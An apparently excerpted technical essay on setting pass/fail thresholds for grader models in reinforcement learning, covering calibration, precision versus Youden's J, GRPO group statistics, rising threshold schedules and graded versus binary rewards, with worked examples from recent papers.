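In the Angoff method, panellists estimate how likely a borderline candidate is to get each question right. Lin, a specialist in educational measurement, notes that the method doesn't suit written answers very well. A rubric avoids part of this problem by listing criteria that a written answer either meets or doesn't.

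Suppose a panel thinks that a borderline answer to the chest pain question has a 0.95 probability of advising immediate emergency evaluation (2 points), 0.7 of mentioning a call to emergency services (2 points), 0.5 of naming urgent symptoms (1 point) and 0.05 of giving unsafe medication instructions (−2 points). Its expected score is

2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.05 = 3.7

Scores are whole numbers, so the threshold has to be 3 or 4. If the criteria are independent, a borderline answer would pass 80% of the time with a threshold of 3 and 63% of the time with a threshold of 4. A borderline answer should pass half the time, and a threshold of 4 comes closer to that.

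This assumes that the judge model always recognises when an answer meets a criterion. If it misses one in ten of the criteria that answers meet, the expected score falls to about 3.3, and a borderline answer passes 51% of the time at a threshold of 4. The threshold applies to the judge's scores, but the panel's estimates don't account for the judge's errors, so someone has to measure them.

When a policy is available, the panel can collect answers that experts consider borderline and count how often the judge credits each criterion. Counting is probably better than guessing these rates, because exam panels have been unreliable at estimating them.

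### The cost of each mistake

Both methods leave open how sure the grader should be before it passes an output. Suppose the grader gives each output a probability p of being good, and that this probability is *calibrated*, which means that 80% of the outputs with p = 0.8 really are good. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. By the exam boards' rule for unequal mistakes, the grader should pass the output when

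p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

A judge model's probability of answering "yes" is often not calibrated. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models the same question about the same video clips. The best threshold was 0.50 for Perception-LM-1B, 0.12 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.89 for Qwen3-VL-2B. If all three had been calibrated, the thresholds would have been nearly the same. Applying the formula to a raw "yes" probability is therefore a mistake. The curve from the experts' sorted sample solves this because it converts each score into the share of outputs that are good.

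Mistakes can also be more serious in some tasks than in others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises against using a single threshold across a safety classifier's categories, because they differ in how common they are and in how serious each mistake is. The same reasoning is a reason not to use one threshold for several training tasks, as the robot assembly project PAKT did with 0.85.

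For a single decision, people can usually estimate roughly how much harm a wrong pass or a wrong fail would do. A wrongly licensed pilot may crash a plane, while a wrongly failed one has to retake the test. In training, a verdict only makes the graded output and similar ones slightly more or less probable. How much harm a wrong verdict does depends on circumstances that nobody knows when the grader gives it.

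The harm from a grading error depends partly on the rest of the group, because GRPO reinforces a bad output more strongly when few others pass. It also depends on whether the error repeats. The effects of random false positives partly cancel over many groups, but if the grader passes any answer with a confident conclusion, the policy can learn to write confident conclusions, and an error that was harmless early in training may ruin the run. A false negative may waste one sample out of thousands, or it may withhold reward from the only correct solution the policy has found to a hard problem.

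Developers can get around this by trying several cost ratios to see how far the threshold moves, or by directly requiring, for example, that nine in ten passes be good.

### A worked example

Suppose 30% of a policy's outputs are good. The good outputs' scores follow a bell curve around 0.75 and the bad outputs' scores follow one around 0.55, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Let k be C_FP / C_FN, the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative. The cheapest threshold is then

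threshold = 0.65 + 0.05 × ln(k × 0.7 / 0.3)

where 0.65 is the midpoint between the two averages, and 0.05 is the variance of the scores, 0.01, divided by the distance between the averages, 0.2. With k = 1, the threshold minimises the total number of errors and comes to about 0.69. With k = 3 it comes to about 0.75.

J is highest when the threshold is at the midpoint, where the two bell curves cross. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) also arrives at a midpoint in a theoretical model with good and bad classes of output. Its measure of quality gives equal weight to separating the classes and to treating outputs within a class alike.

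Out of 1,000 outputs, 300 of them good, the three thresholds give these results:

| Aim | Threshold | Good outputs that pass | Bad outputs that pass | Share of passes that are good | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest J | 0.65 | 252 | 111 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Fewest errors | 0.69 | 215 | 54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| False positives cost three times as much | 0.75 | 153 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

Raising the threshold from the lowest value to the highest rejects 94 more bad outputs and 99 more good ones. If false positives were weighted ten times as heavily as false negatives, the threshold would be about 0.81, and only 28% of the good outputs would pass.

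An output that scores exactly 0.65 has only a 30% chance of being good, so the threshold that maximises J passes some outputs that are more likely bad than good. This happens because J compares rates within each class and ignores class sizes. When good outputs are the minority, maximising J amounts to treating false positives as less serious than false negatives. Here a false positive counts three-sevenths as much as a false negative, a weighting few developers would choose deliberately.

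Ignoring the class sizes also has an advantage, because the threshold does not change when they do. Suppose training raises the share of good outputs to 70% and the two bell curves stay where they are. The threshold that maximises J remains at 0.65, and the share of passing outputs that are good rises from 0.69 to 0.93. The threshold for k = 3 falls from 0.75 to 0.66, because a middling score is now much more likely to belong to a good output. A developer who kept the k = 3 threshold at 0.75 would fail nearly half the good outputs, even though far fewer outputs were now bad.

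The chosen threshold can also depend on the mix of good and bad outputs in the labelled sample. *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025), on generating video from text, chose the threshold for its vision-language models by maximising the proportion of correct verdicts on 40,000 image-caption pairs. This method gives the fewest errors only on data with the same mix as the sample. In the worked example, a labelled sample that was half good and half bad would give a threshold of 0.65, although 0.69 is right for the policy's actual outputs. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this dependence by maximising J, on the grounds that J treats both classes equally.

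### Precision or J?

A grader's *precision* is the share of the outputs it passes that are good. Some researchers want it as high as possible, even if many good outputs fail. *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (2026) describes a video grader whose false positive rate was below 1% in all four task areas. It missed some successes, often scoring them 2 out of 3 when the video was ambiguous. According to the paper, this caution is justified because a false success signal may reinforce unsuccessful behaviour.

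The analysis by Rad and colleagues suggests using J instead, because the sign of J determines whether GRPO improves the policy. In the worked example, increasing the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 raises precision from 0.69 to 0.90 but lowers J from 0.68 to 0.49.

Much of the disagreement arises because training methods treat failed outputs differently. Some methods discard them and train the policy to imitate the outputs that pass. With these methods, a false negative means drawing one more sample, while a false positive trains the policy to imitate a bad output, so high precision makes sense as long as enough outputs pass. GRPO also pushes the policy away from outputs that fail, so a false negative makes a good output less likely.

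Under GRPO, a strict threshold reduces the gap between the average advantages of good and bad outputs by a smaller percentage than it reduces J. Rad and colleagues show that this gap equals J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, the gap is 1.42 at a threshold of 0.65, 1.44 at 0.69 and 1.29 at 0.75. Between 0.65 and 0.75, J falls by 29% but the gap falls by only 9%, because rewards vary less when passes are rarer. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the gap would fall by the full 29%.

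The calculation ignores groups in which nothing passes. If each group has eight outputs and 30% of outputs are good on every prompt, about 3% of groups would have no pass at a threshold of 0.65, and 22% at 0.75. A threshold near 0.69 looks like a reasonable compromise here. A stricter one would be worth the additional groups with no pass if the policy could learn to produce outputs that the grader wrongly passes. Both conclusions are inferences from the formula, and no training experiment has compared these thresholds.

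In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) prioritized precision when setting the threshold for a system that imitates only the attempts that pass. They trained a robot arm on tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard. To save time on the real robot, they generated 500 imaginary attempts per task in each round, using a model that produces video of what would happen if the robot took certain actions. A vision-language model then judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Its plain yes-or-no answers let too many failures through, so the researchers passed an attempt only if the model's probability of "yes" was above 0.8.

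They checked the two rules against human labels on 40 attempts, 22 of them successful:

| Rule | Successes passed | Failures passed | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes or no | 15 of 22 | 8 of 18 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 of 22 | 2 of 18 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

The stricter rule was better on both measures, so there was no trade-off between them. It rejected more than half of the successful attempts, but the video model could easily generate more. The sample was small, however. Two of the 18 failures passed, which is compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 35%. The robot's average success rate rose from 46% to 87% after two rounds, compared with 75% for a version that imitated only its real successes. Guo and colleagues didn't train with any other threshold, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on setting it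 at 0.8.

### Testing a threshold before training

Sharony and colleagues also tested whether the threshold that looked best on labelled data trained the best agent. Their agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It stored its past experience and learned from it repeatedly, and a vision-language model picked out promising clips for it to revisit more often. The threshold therefore set the priority for replay, while the reward still came from the game.

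They collected 2,000 clips from agents at six stages of training, from random behaviour to full competence, which partly addresses the problem that a policy's outputs change during training. The game's records showed which clips contained a success. For each threshold they calculated *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. This equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks thresholds in the same order as J. They then trained new agents with three of the thresholds and with the raw score, using three runs for each.

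| Threshold | Balanced accuracy on clips | Final success rate | Steps to reach 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.66 | 53% | 755,000 (two of three runs) |
| 0.45 | 0.87 | 100% | 547,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 100% | 357,000 |
| Raw score | – | 100% | 537,000 |

The thresholds ranked in the same order on the labelled clips as in training, which suggests that labelled clips may help in choosing a threshold before training. With three runs per threshold, the difference in speed between 0.45 and 0.50 could be luck, but the poor result at 0.40 is less likely to be. For Gemma, a threshold of 0.12 chosen from the clips gave a 100% success rate over five runs, compared with 80% for the raw score.

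The experiment is weaker evidence on the choice between precision and J. Sharony and colleagues tried no threshold above 0.50 in training, although 0.55 did almost as well on the clips. Precision at 0.50 was only 0.69, with 185 false positives and 3 false negatives. But 137 of the false positives were still useful, because they showed the agent getting the key, opening the door or reaching another milestone. Wrongly chosen clips also did limited harm, because at least half of each training batch came at random from the whole store. A false positive in a reward would probably do more harm.

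*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many graders to select the best of several answers. Weaver doesn't train the model that writes the answers. One experiment compared using the raw scores with three ways of setting a threshold: fixing it at 0.5, setting it so that the share of answers that pass matches the share that are correct, and setting it so that only the top 15% pass.

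The differences in selection accuracy were modest. Raw scores did well when there were plenty of labels, and simple thresholds were more robust when labels were scarce. The top 15% rule did particularly well on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which most answers were wrong. In a separate comparison, which used a statistical model that learned to combine the graders, raw scores beat pass/fail verdicts by about 3 to 6 percentage points on all five benchmarks.

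A few labels made a larger difference. Weaver's average accuracy was 79.0% with a simple threshold, 84.5% when 1% of the data had labels, and 87.5% when 5% did. Labelling more than 5% didn't help. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the simple threshold as 0.5 in one place and as the median score in another, so the result supports labelling a sample more strongly than it counts against either threshold. A reward may be more sensitive to the threshold than Weaver was, because Weaver can offset one grader's badly placed threshold with the other graders' verdicts.

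Some training methods pass a fixed percentage of outputs, which exam boards call a relative standard. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) usually sets its threshold at the median score, so that half the samples count as desirable. This guarantees both passes and fails without expert labels, and it still works if the grader's scores are all high or all low. But half the samples would pass even if all of them were bad. In the worked example, passing the top 30% would put the threshold at about 0.68, close to the point of fewest errors, but choosing 30% depended on already knowing that 30% of the outputs were good.

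A developer with enough computing power can skip the labels and train with several thresholds. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) did this for a task in which a language model estimates a set of preferences and gets a reward of 1 if its estimate is similar enough to the truth. With standard training, the final score was 55.3 at a threshold of 0.85, 42.0 at 0.88, 33.7 at 0.90 and 4.3 at 0.95. The paper used 0.88 in its main experiments because it considered training stable from 0.85 to 0.90, even though 0.85 had scored much higher. The final score was a pass rate based on similarity. If each model was scored with the same threshold it was trained on, a lower threshold would have raised the score even if the estimates were no better. Trial runs can identify the best threshold only if they all use the same measure of success.

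## What happens to training when the threshold is raised or lowered?

If a pass threshold is too low, a mediocre output earns the same reward as an excellent one, so nothing pushes the policy beyond mediocre. If it is too high, almost no output passes, and the rewards barely show which attempts were better. Under GRPO, both problems produce more groups in which every output gets the same verdict, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

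### How often a group contains both verdicts

Suppose each output to a prompt passes with probability p, independently of the others. All G outputs in the group pass with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability that the group contains at least one pass and at least one fail is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
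| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With eight outputs per group, more than 80% of groups contain both passes and failures at any pass rate from 0.2 to 0.8, so the threshold can be off by a lot within that range. At a pass rate of 0.05, the policy learns nothing from two-thirds of the groups. The same is true at 0.95, because the formula is symmetric.

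Mixed groups are even rarer when pass rates differ between prompts. If the policy passes half the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, its overall pass rate is still 5%, but only about 10% of groups are mixed, rather than 34%. Because the formula is concave in p, applying it to the average pass rate gives an upper limit on the share of mixed groups.

Larger groups can make up for a strict threshold, though generating 64 outputs takes eight times as much compute as generating 8. They help less when the threshold is lenient. If a policy passes 95% of the time, a group of 64 will usually contain a fail, but the update only teaches the policy to avoid the remaining fails, not to improve on an adequate pass.

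A lenient threshold is also harder to notice than a strict one, because the average reward climbs and levels off near the top of the chart, as it would in a successful run. A strict threshold keeps the average reward near the bottom.

### Three thresholds in a video task

Both failures seem to have occurred in an experiment in *OPERA* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The system finds an object in a video from a description that can combine text, speech, sounds and a reference picture. A language model that also handles images and sound draws a box around the object in one frame, and a separate program then traces the object's outline and follows it through the video. Ni and colleagues used GRPO, with groups of eight, to improve the boxes.

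The score for a box is its *overlap* with the correct one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A box passes if its overlap reaches the threshold. The reward for the whole output is

reward = 0.8 × F1 + 0.2 × format

where F1 is twice the number of passing boxes, divided by the number of boxes drawn plus the number of correct boxes. With one object and one drawn box, F1 is either 1 or 0. With several objects it can fall in between, so the reward is binary for each box but not for each output. The format part rewards the model for writing out its reasoning and giving the boxes as a readable list.

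Ni and colleagues trained at each of three thresholds for 4,000 steps. They scored the results on 6,791 test samples, averaging how well the traced region and its outline matched the real object.

| Overlap threshold | Reward during training | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Reached about 0.75 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | Rose steadily from 0.48 to 0.80 | 53.3 |
| 0.7 | Stayed near 0.20 for the first 1,500 steps | 21.0 |

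A box that contains the whole object can pass with up to 3.3 times the correct area at a threshold of 0.3, twice the area at 0.5, and about 1.4 times at 0.7. Ni and colleagues conclude that the policy trained at 0.3 learned to draw oversized boxes. That would explain why its reward was close to the best run's while its segmentation score was half as good, but they don't report box sizes.

At 0.7, the reward stayed at about what an output earns for perfect formatting and no passing box. Presumably hardly any boxes passed.

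But a lack of passes should leave a policy roughly where it started, and this one probably got much worse. The only untrained score that Ni and colleagues give is 37.9, but it comes from a version without the stages that choose the frame and turn sounds and pictures into text, so it isn't comparable. Those stages add 11.2 points to the trained system. If they add about as much to the untrained one, the fair baseline is about 49. Against that baseline, training at 0.5 gained roughly 4 points, while training at 0.3 lost about 22 and training at 0.7 lost about 28.

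The format reward may explain some of the damage at 0.7. When no box in a group passes, the outputs can still differ in format, and GRPO magnifies these small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. If one output of eight is badly formatted, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, however poor their boxes are. In a separate test with the threshold at 0.5, raising the format's share of the reward from 0.2 to 0.6 lowered the score to 25.0. The same model also chooses the frame and describes the sounds, so bad training could have harmed those stages too.

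Ni and colleagues report only one run per threshold. They used the final version of each model and had no validation set for choosing a better one, so a run that collapsed late would look like the result of a bad threshold. They also compared the thresholds on the test set, which makes the best one look slightly better than it is. Still, differences of 27 and 32 points are unlikely to be mostly chance. The experiment is good evidence that the threshold can matter a great deal, but it only weakly supports 0.5 as the best value.

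### Testing every threshold against the same standard

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison on a simpler task. The researchers trained an image-recognition network, rather than a language model, to draw a box around an object in a photograph. Some runs rewarded boxes that overlapped the correct box by more than 0.5, and others required more than 0.75. The training method, MaxRL, samples a group of outputs as GRPO does, but gives more weight to inputs that rarely get a pass. The researchers then measured how many boxes met each of three fixed standards.

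| Threshold in training | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |

The network trained at 0.5 learned to draw boxes that were little better than they needed to be to pass. The network trained at the stricter threshold did much better on the stricter standards and no worse on the loosest one.

The strict threshold may have worked so well because samples were easy to generate. Ramasubramanian and colleagues used groups of 16 to 1,024 boxes, and a group of 1,024 almost always contains both passing and failing boxes even when only 1% of boxes pass. Few developers could generate that many long answers with a language model. With the lenient threshold, results on the stricter standards levelled off even when the groups were larger.

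The preference-estimation experiment, in which scores fell as the threshold rose, is much harder to interpret. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model asked a simulated user to choose between pairs of films. After up to ten rounds, the model estimated how much weight the user gave to each attribute of a film. The threshold applied to the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when the two sets are in the same proportions.

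They trained with PPO, an older method that uses a critic, and with a variant that ends conversations early once the model stops making progress.

| Threshold | PPO | PPO with early cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.33% | 63.00% |
| 0.88 | 42.00% | 49.00% |
| 0.90 | 33.67% | 37.67% |
| 0.95 | 4.33% | 3.67% |

The percentages are the share of test estimates that passed. Zou and colleagues define the reward and the measure of success in the same way, so the test almost certainly became stricter along with the training, and the rows can't be compared with each other.

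A policy that learned nothing about the user could produce a similar decline. Suppose there are many attributes and their true weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A policy that ignored the user's answers and gave every attribute the same weight would have an average similarity of about 0.87. It would pass most of the time at a threshold of 0.85 and much less often at 0.95.

The two methods can still be compared fairly within a row. At the three lower thresholds, the early cutoff scored 4 to 8 points higher than ordinary PPO. At 0.95 it passed 11 of the 300 test problems and ordinary PPO passed 13, as one would expect if neither method had learned much. This supports Zou and colleagues' belief that 0.95 was too strict, but only indirectly, because they give no untrained score at that threshold.

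### Raising the threshold during training

A developer can start with a lenient threshold and tighten it as the policy improves. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) compares this approach with fixed thresholds for training a model to locate objects in photographs. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the model learned quickly but later got worse. With 0.99, it became more precise but learned much more slowly. A schedule of 0.85 for the first 10% of training, 0.95 for the next 15% and 0.99 for the rest avoided both problems.

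When the schedule raised the threshold only from 0.7 to 0.85, the model stopped improving too soon. A schedule that started at 0.9 slowed early learning.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MedLoc-R1*, raised the threshold according to performance instead of on a timetable. Their model draws boxes around skin lesions, heel bones and thyroid nodules in medical images. The overlap threshold rises from 0.3 through 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.8. It moves up only when, over the last 30 steps, enough boxes have passed, the pass rate has been steady, and the average overlap has exceeded the threshold by at least 0.1. The required pass rate is 80% at first and lower at the stricter thresholds.

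They compared this with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and with their own version of the three-stage timetable. They ran each method three times, using GRPO with groups of eight. The table shows the percentage of test images on which the overlap reached 0.5 and, after the slash, 0.8.

| Images | Fixed at 0.5 | Raised on a timetable | Raised with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 64.7 / 18.6 | 88.9 / 64.4 | 94.5 / 76.0 |
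| Heel X-rays | 66.8 / 4.2 | 67.6 / 25.1 | 94.2 / 47.4 |
| Thyroid ultrasound | 43.0 / 10.9 | 43.5 / 15.6 | 66.2 / 29.6 |

The model trained with the threshold fixed at an overlap of 0.5 throughout did worst even at reaching 0.5, which was all it was rewarded for.

Yang and colleagues blame groups in which every box failed. Before training, the model reached an overlap of 0.5 on 36% of skin images, 14% of heel images and 10% of thyroid images. By the formula, at most about 97%, 69% and 56% of groups could then have been mixed. All-fail groups are a plausible explanation for the heel and thyroid results, but for the skin results only if the model nearly always succeeded on some images and nearly always failed on others. Evaluating after 1,000 steps also favours methods that learn quickly, so training with the fixed threshold might have caught up later.

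Raising the threshold at a poor pace lost much of the benefit. On the skin images, a rule that raised it quickly and on weaker evidence reached an overlap of 0.5 only 71.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the standard rule in the same tests. Surprisingly, a version that always raised the threshold by 0.15 did so only 79.6% of the time, although it would have gone through 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8, almost the same sequence as the standard rule. Using 0.75 instead of 0.7 late in training seems unlikely to lower the rate by 15 points. Either the timing of the increases differed a lot or the results vary more between runs than the table suggests.

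The two papers disagree about whether adjusting the threshold to performance helps. *One RL to See Them All* also tested an adaptive schedule, based on the share of boxes that passed, and found no clear advantage over the timetable. Perhaps its timetable already suited the model, whereas the one in Yang's experiment tightened too early for the heel and thyroid images. The two schedules in Yang's comparison may also have used different thresholds, so the adaptive rule may not account for the whole gap. Since the right timetable isn't known in advance, a rule that tightens the threshold only as the policy improves is probably the safer choice on an unfamiliar task.

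Rising thresholds are becoming common for this kind of work. *RAU* (2025), which locates anatomical structures by comparison with a labelled image, also starts at 0.5 and tightens gradually. In all these tasks, the grader calculates overlap with a known correct box, so even low scores are accurate. A language model judging essays may be unable to tell a bad essay from a slightly less bad one, in which case a lenient early threshold would reward noise. Using a rising threshold for essays would mean extrapolating from these box-overlap tasks.

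### Letting each group set its own threshold

A single threshold that suits the average prompt can still pass every output on an easy prompt and none on a hard one. One solution is to pass the highest-scoring half of each prompt's group of outputs. Unless scores tie, every group then contains both passes and fails, and each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each fail −1.

Like any relative standard, this does not depend on how good the group is overall. Even if all eight outputs are excellent, the update pushes the policy away from four of them. Reinforcing the best of a bad group can be useful when the score measures real progress, since a box with an overlap of 0.2 is a step towards one with 0.5. It is useless or harmful when none of the outputs is any closer to a good one than the others.

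TailRL, a method by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, applies every threshold from 0 to 1 at once instead of using a single chosen one. Each threshold has the same small amount of credit, and the outputs that clear it share that credit equally.

The eight outputs in the earlier example scored 0.92, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.49, 0.35 and 0.20. All eight clear the thresholds below 0.20, so they split the 0.20 of credit there equally and get 0.025 each. Only the best output clears the thresholds between 0.81 and 0.92, so it gets all 0.11 of the credit there. In total, the best output gets 0.28, the second-best 0.17 and the worst 0.025. The training program then subtracts the group's mean, 0.115, from each total to get the advantages.

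If every output in a group clears a threshold, each output gets the same credit for it, and that credit disappears when the program subtracts the group's mean. The emphasis therefore moves to higher thresholds as the policy improves, without a schedule. The resulting reward is graded, because it preserves differences in score, but it depends on the other outputs in the group.

### Separating the standard from the training threshold

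A training threshold determines which attempts pass and what the policy can learn from them. The best threshold for learning changes as the policy improves, so it makes sense to set it separately from the standard for the finished model. That standard should stay fixed while the developer compares training runs, but the training threshold can change whenever doing so leads to better results by that standard.

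The training reward drops each time the threshold rises, so it can't replace a test against the fixed standard. A policy that passes 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.45 may pass only 50% of the time at 0.6 without getting worse.

The box-drawing experiments suggest ending with a training threshold above the standard if the policy can reach it. Yang's most successful schedule raised the threshold to 0.8 and also improved results at 0.5, and the network that Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained at 0.75 did as well at 0.5 as the one trained at 0.5. This isn't possible when the standard is already the maximum score, as when a program must pass every test.

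A developer can choose the starting threshold before any training by having the grader score one batch of groups, then counting how many groups would contain both passes and fails at each possible threshold. If only a tenth of the groups are mixed at the intended threshold and most are mixed at a lower one, training should probably start at the lower one. The count doesn't measure whether the lower threshold rewards anything worth learning, so someone should also read a few of the outputs that only just pass.

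## Do graded rewards train better policies than pass/fail rewards?

A developer can avoid choosing a training threshold by using the grader's score as the reward. Compared with pass/fail rewards, graded rewards have trained clearly better policies in some experiments and clearly worse ones in some, and in others made no difference. Most of these experiments also changed something besides the reward. One might expect graded rewards to do better because a score keeps the difference between a near miss and a hopeless attempt.

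### What a cut throws away

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that quality tends to rise steadily with the score. Replacing the score with a pass or a fail multiplies the correlation between reward and quality by

φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of outputs that pass, z is the threshold's distance from the mean in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point.

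| Share that passes | Correlation is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.58 |
| 5% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.27 |

The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned about this loss in a 1983 article, *The Cost of Dichotomization*. Many researchers in his field were splitting people into high and low scorers before analysing their data.

Applying the arithmetic to training is a fairly direct inference. GRPO standardises the rewards in each group, so how strongly an update favours better outputs depends on the correlation between reward and quality. A threshold at the median would weaken that preference by a fifth, and one that only 5% of outputs pass would weaken it by more than half.

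When the goal itself is pass or fail, the same arithmetic favors the pass/fail reward. If a program is worthless unless it passes every test, a pass/fail reward measures its quality exactly, whereas a graded reward only approximates it. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the graded reward's correlation with the goal would be 0.80 if half the programs succeeded and 0.58 if a tenth did.

### What a cut may protect against

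Some differences in score are unrelated to quality. Suppose eight outputs are all good, but four score 0.93 and four score 0.91 because the grader scores longer answers slightly higher. With the raw score as the reward, the longer answers get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1, the same as if half the group were excellent and half worthless. With a pass threshold of 0.9, all eight pass and every advantage is zero.

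Whether a pass threshold helps overall depends on how clearly the scores separate good outputs from bad ones. In the earlier worked example, good outputs averaged 0.75 and bad ones 0.55. The threshold with the fewest errors put their average advantages 1.44 apart. Using the raw score as the reward would be slightly better, putting them 1.47 apart.

If the good outputs averaged 0.85 instead, the best threshold would give a gap of 1.87, compared with 1.76 for the raw score. The two groups would barely overlap, so most of the remaining variation in score would be noise within each group, which the threshold would remove.

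### Partial credit for programs

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared pass/fail and graded rewards on programming problems. The pass/fail reward required a program to pass every test, while the graded reward was the share of tests it passed.

Three models trained on 3,521 problems for 768 updates, generating 16 programs for each of 64 problems in every update. All three used GRPO. One also used RLOO, a similar method that compares each reward with the mean of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The graded and pass/fail runs differed only in the reward.

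The table shows results on 403 test problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does.

| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, graded | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
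| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial-credit and pass/fail rewards produced almost the same pass@1 scores, except on Qwen3-4B, where partial credit scored 2.2 points lower. Partial credit also scored lower on pass@16 in all four comparisons. Each figure is a single result with no measure of variation between runs, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain four gaps in the same direction, although all four come from the same test problems.

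Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned clearly faster at first with partial credit than with binary rewards, but the binary run later caught up. The early lead was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the reward differences between incomplete programs when few programs pass every test.

By the end, the two GRPO runs with the DeepSeek model could solve nearly the same training problems. Both solved 2,650 and neither solved 774, which left 97 that one run solved and the other didn't.

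Two refinements made little difference. Weighting harder tests more heavily gave a pass@1 of 40.4 and a pass@16 of 55.3. Using partial credit for the first 256 updates and the binary reward after that gave 40.6 and 57.8, about the same as using the binary reward throughout.

Many programs passed some tests but not all, so the graded reward was not almost binary. Among groups in which the rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different values, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups scored between 0 and 1.

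Li and colleagues then tested whether partial credit pushed the policy toward correct solutions. They took 392 problems on which no program in the group passed every test, and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write a correct solution to each. One small update based on the group's partial credit hardly changed the policy's probability of writing the correct solution. When they added a rewritten version of that solution to the group, the probability rose noticeably with both partial-credit and pass/fail rewards.

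One possible reason is that the effects of programs in the same group partly cancelled out. In updates based on one program at a time, some programs made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely.

DeepSeek-R1 also sorted the failed programs into those that needed only a small fix and those that took the wrong approach, such as programs that were far too slow. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 groups. In 116 of those, a program with the wrong approach passed more tests than any fixable one.

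One problem was to find, for every cell in a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each cell, and it passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it run out of time. Another program took a more promising approach but had a bug and passed fewer tests, so partial credit reinforced the slow program and discouraged the promising one.

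In 225 of the 392 groups, at least one program on the wrong track got a positive advantage while at least one fixable program got a negative one. This is weaker evidence against the pass rate than it seems, because a group of 16 can easily contain one such pair even if the pass rate is usually a good guide. In 202 of the 318 groups with both kinds of program, the best fixable program did at least as well as the best one on the wrong track. DeepSeek-R1 also classified programs as on the wrong track if they used a different algorithm from its own solution, though some of those might have led to a correct program.

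These tests help explain why partial credit adds little when nothing passes, but not why pass@16 was lower. Pass@16 may have been lower because partial credit dilutes the reward for complete success. If one program in a group of eight passes every test, four pass 90% of the tests and three pass 10%, the binary reward gives the complete program an advantage of +2.65 and all the others −0.38. With partial credit, the complete program gets +0.97 and each of the four that pass 90% gets +0.72, so the update reinforces those four nearly as strongly as the complete one.

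### Closeness to a human score

Graded rewards did much better in an experiment where the goal was itself a number. Ma, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Eval-R1*, used GRPO to train a model that judges how well a generated image matches its prompt. The policy here is itself a judge, and its reward depends on how close its score comes to a human's:

reward = 1 − 2 × |predicted score − human score| / range of the scale

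If the human score is 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, a prediction of 8 gets a reward of 0.8 and a prediction of 3 gets 0.2. The binary version gave 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for any other, with all other settings unchanged.

The judge's scores correlated more strongly with human scores after training with the graded reward than with the binary one. On a test from the same source as the training data, the rank correlations were 0.59 and 0.47. (The 0.59 seems to come from a version with extra training, in which case the correct figure is 0.58.) On TIFA, which tests a quality the judge hadn't trained on, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.61.

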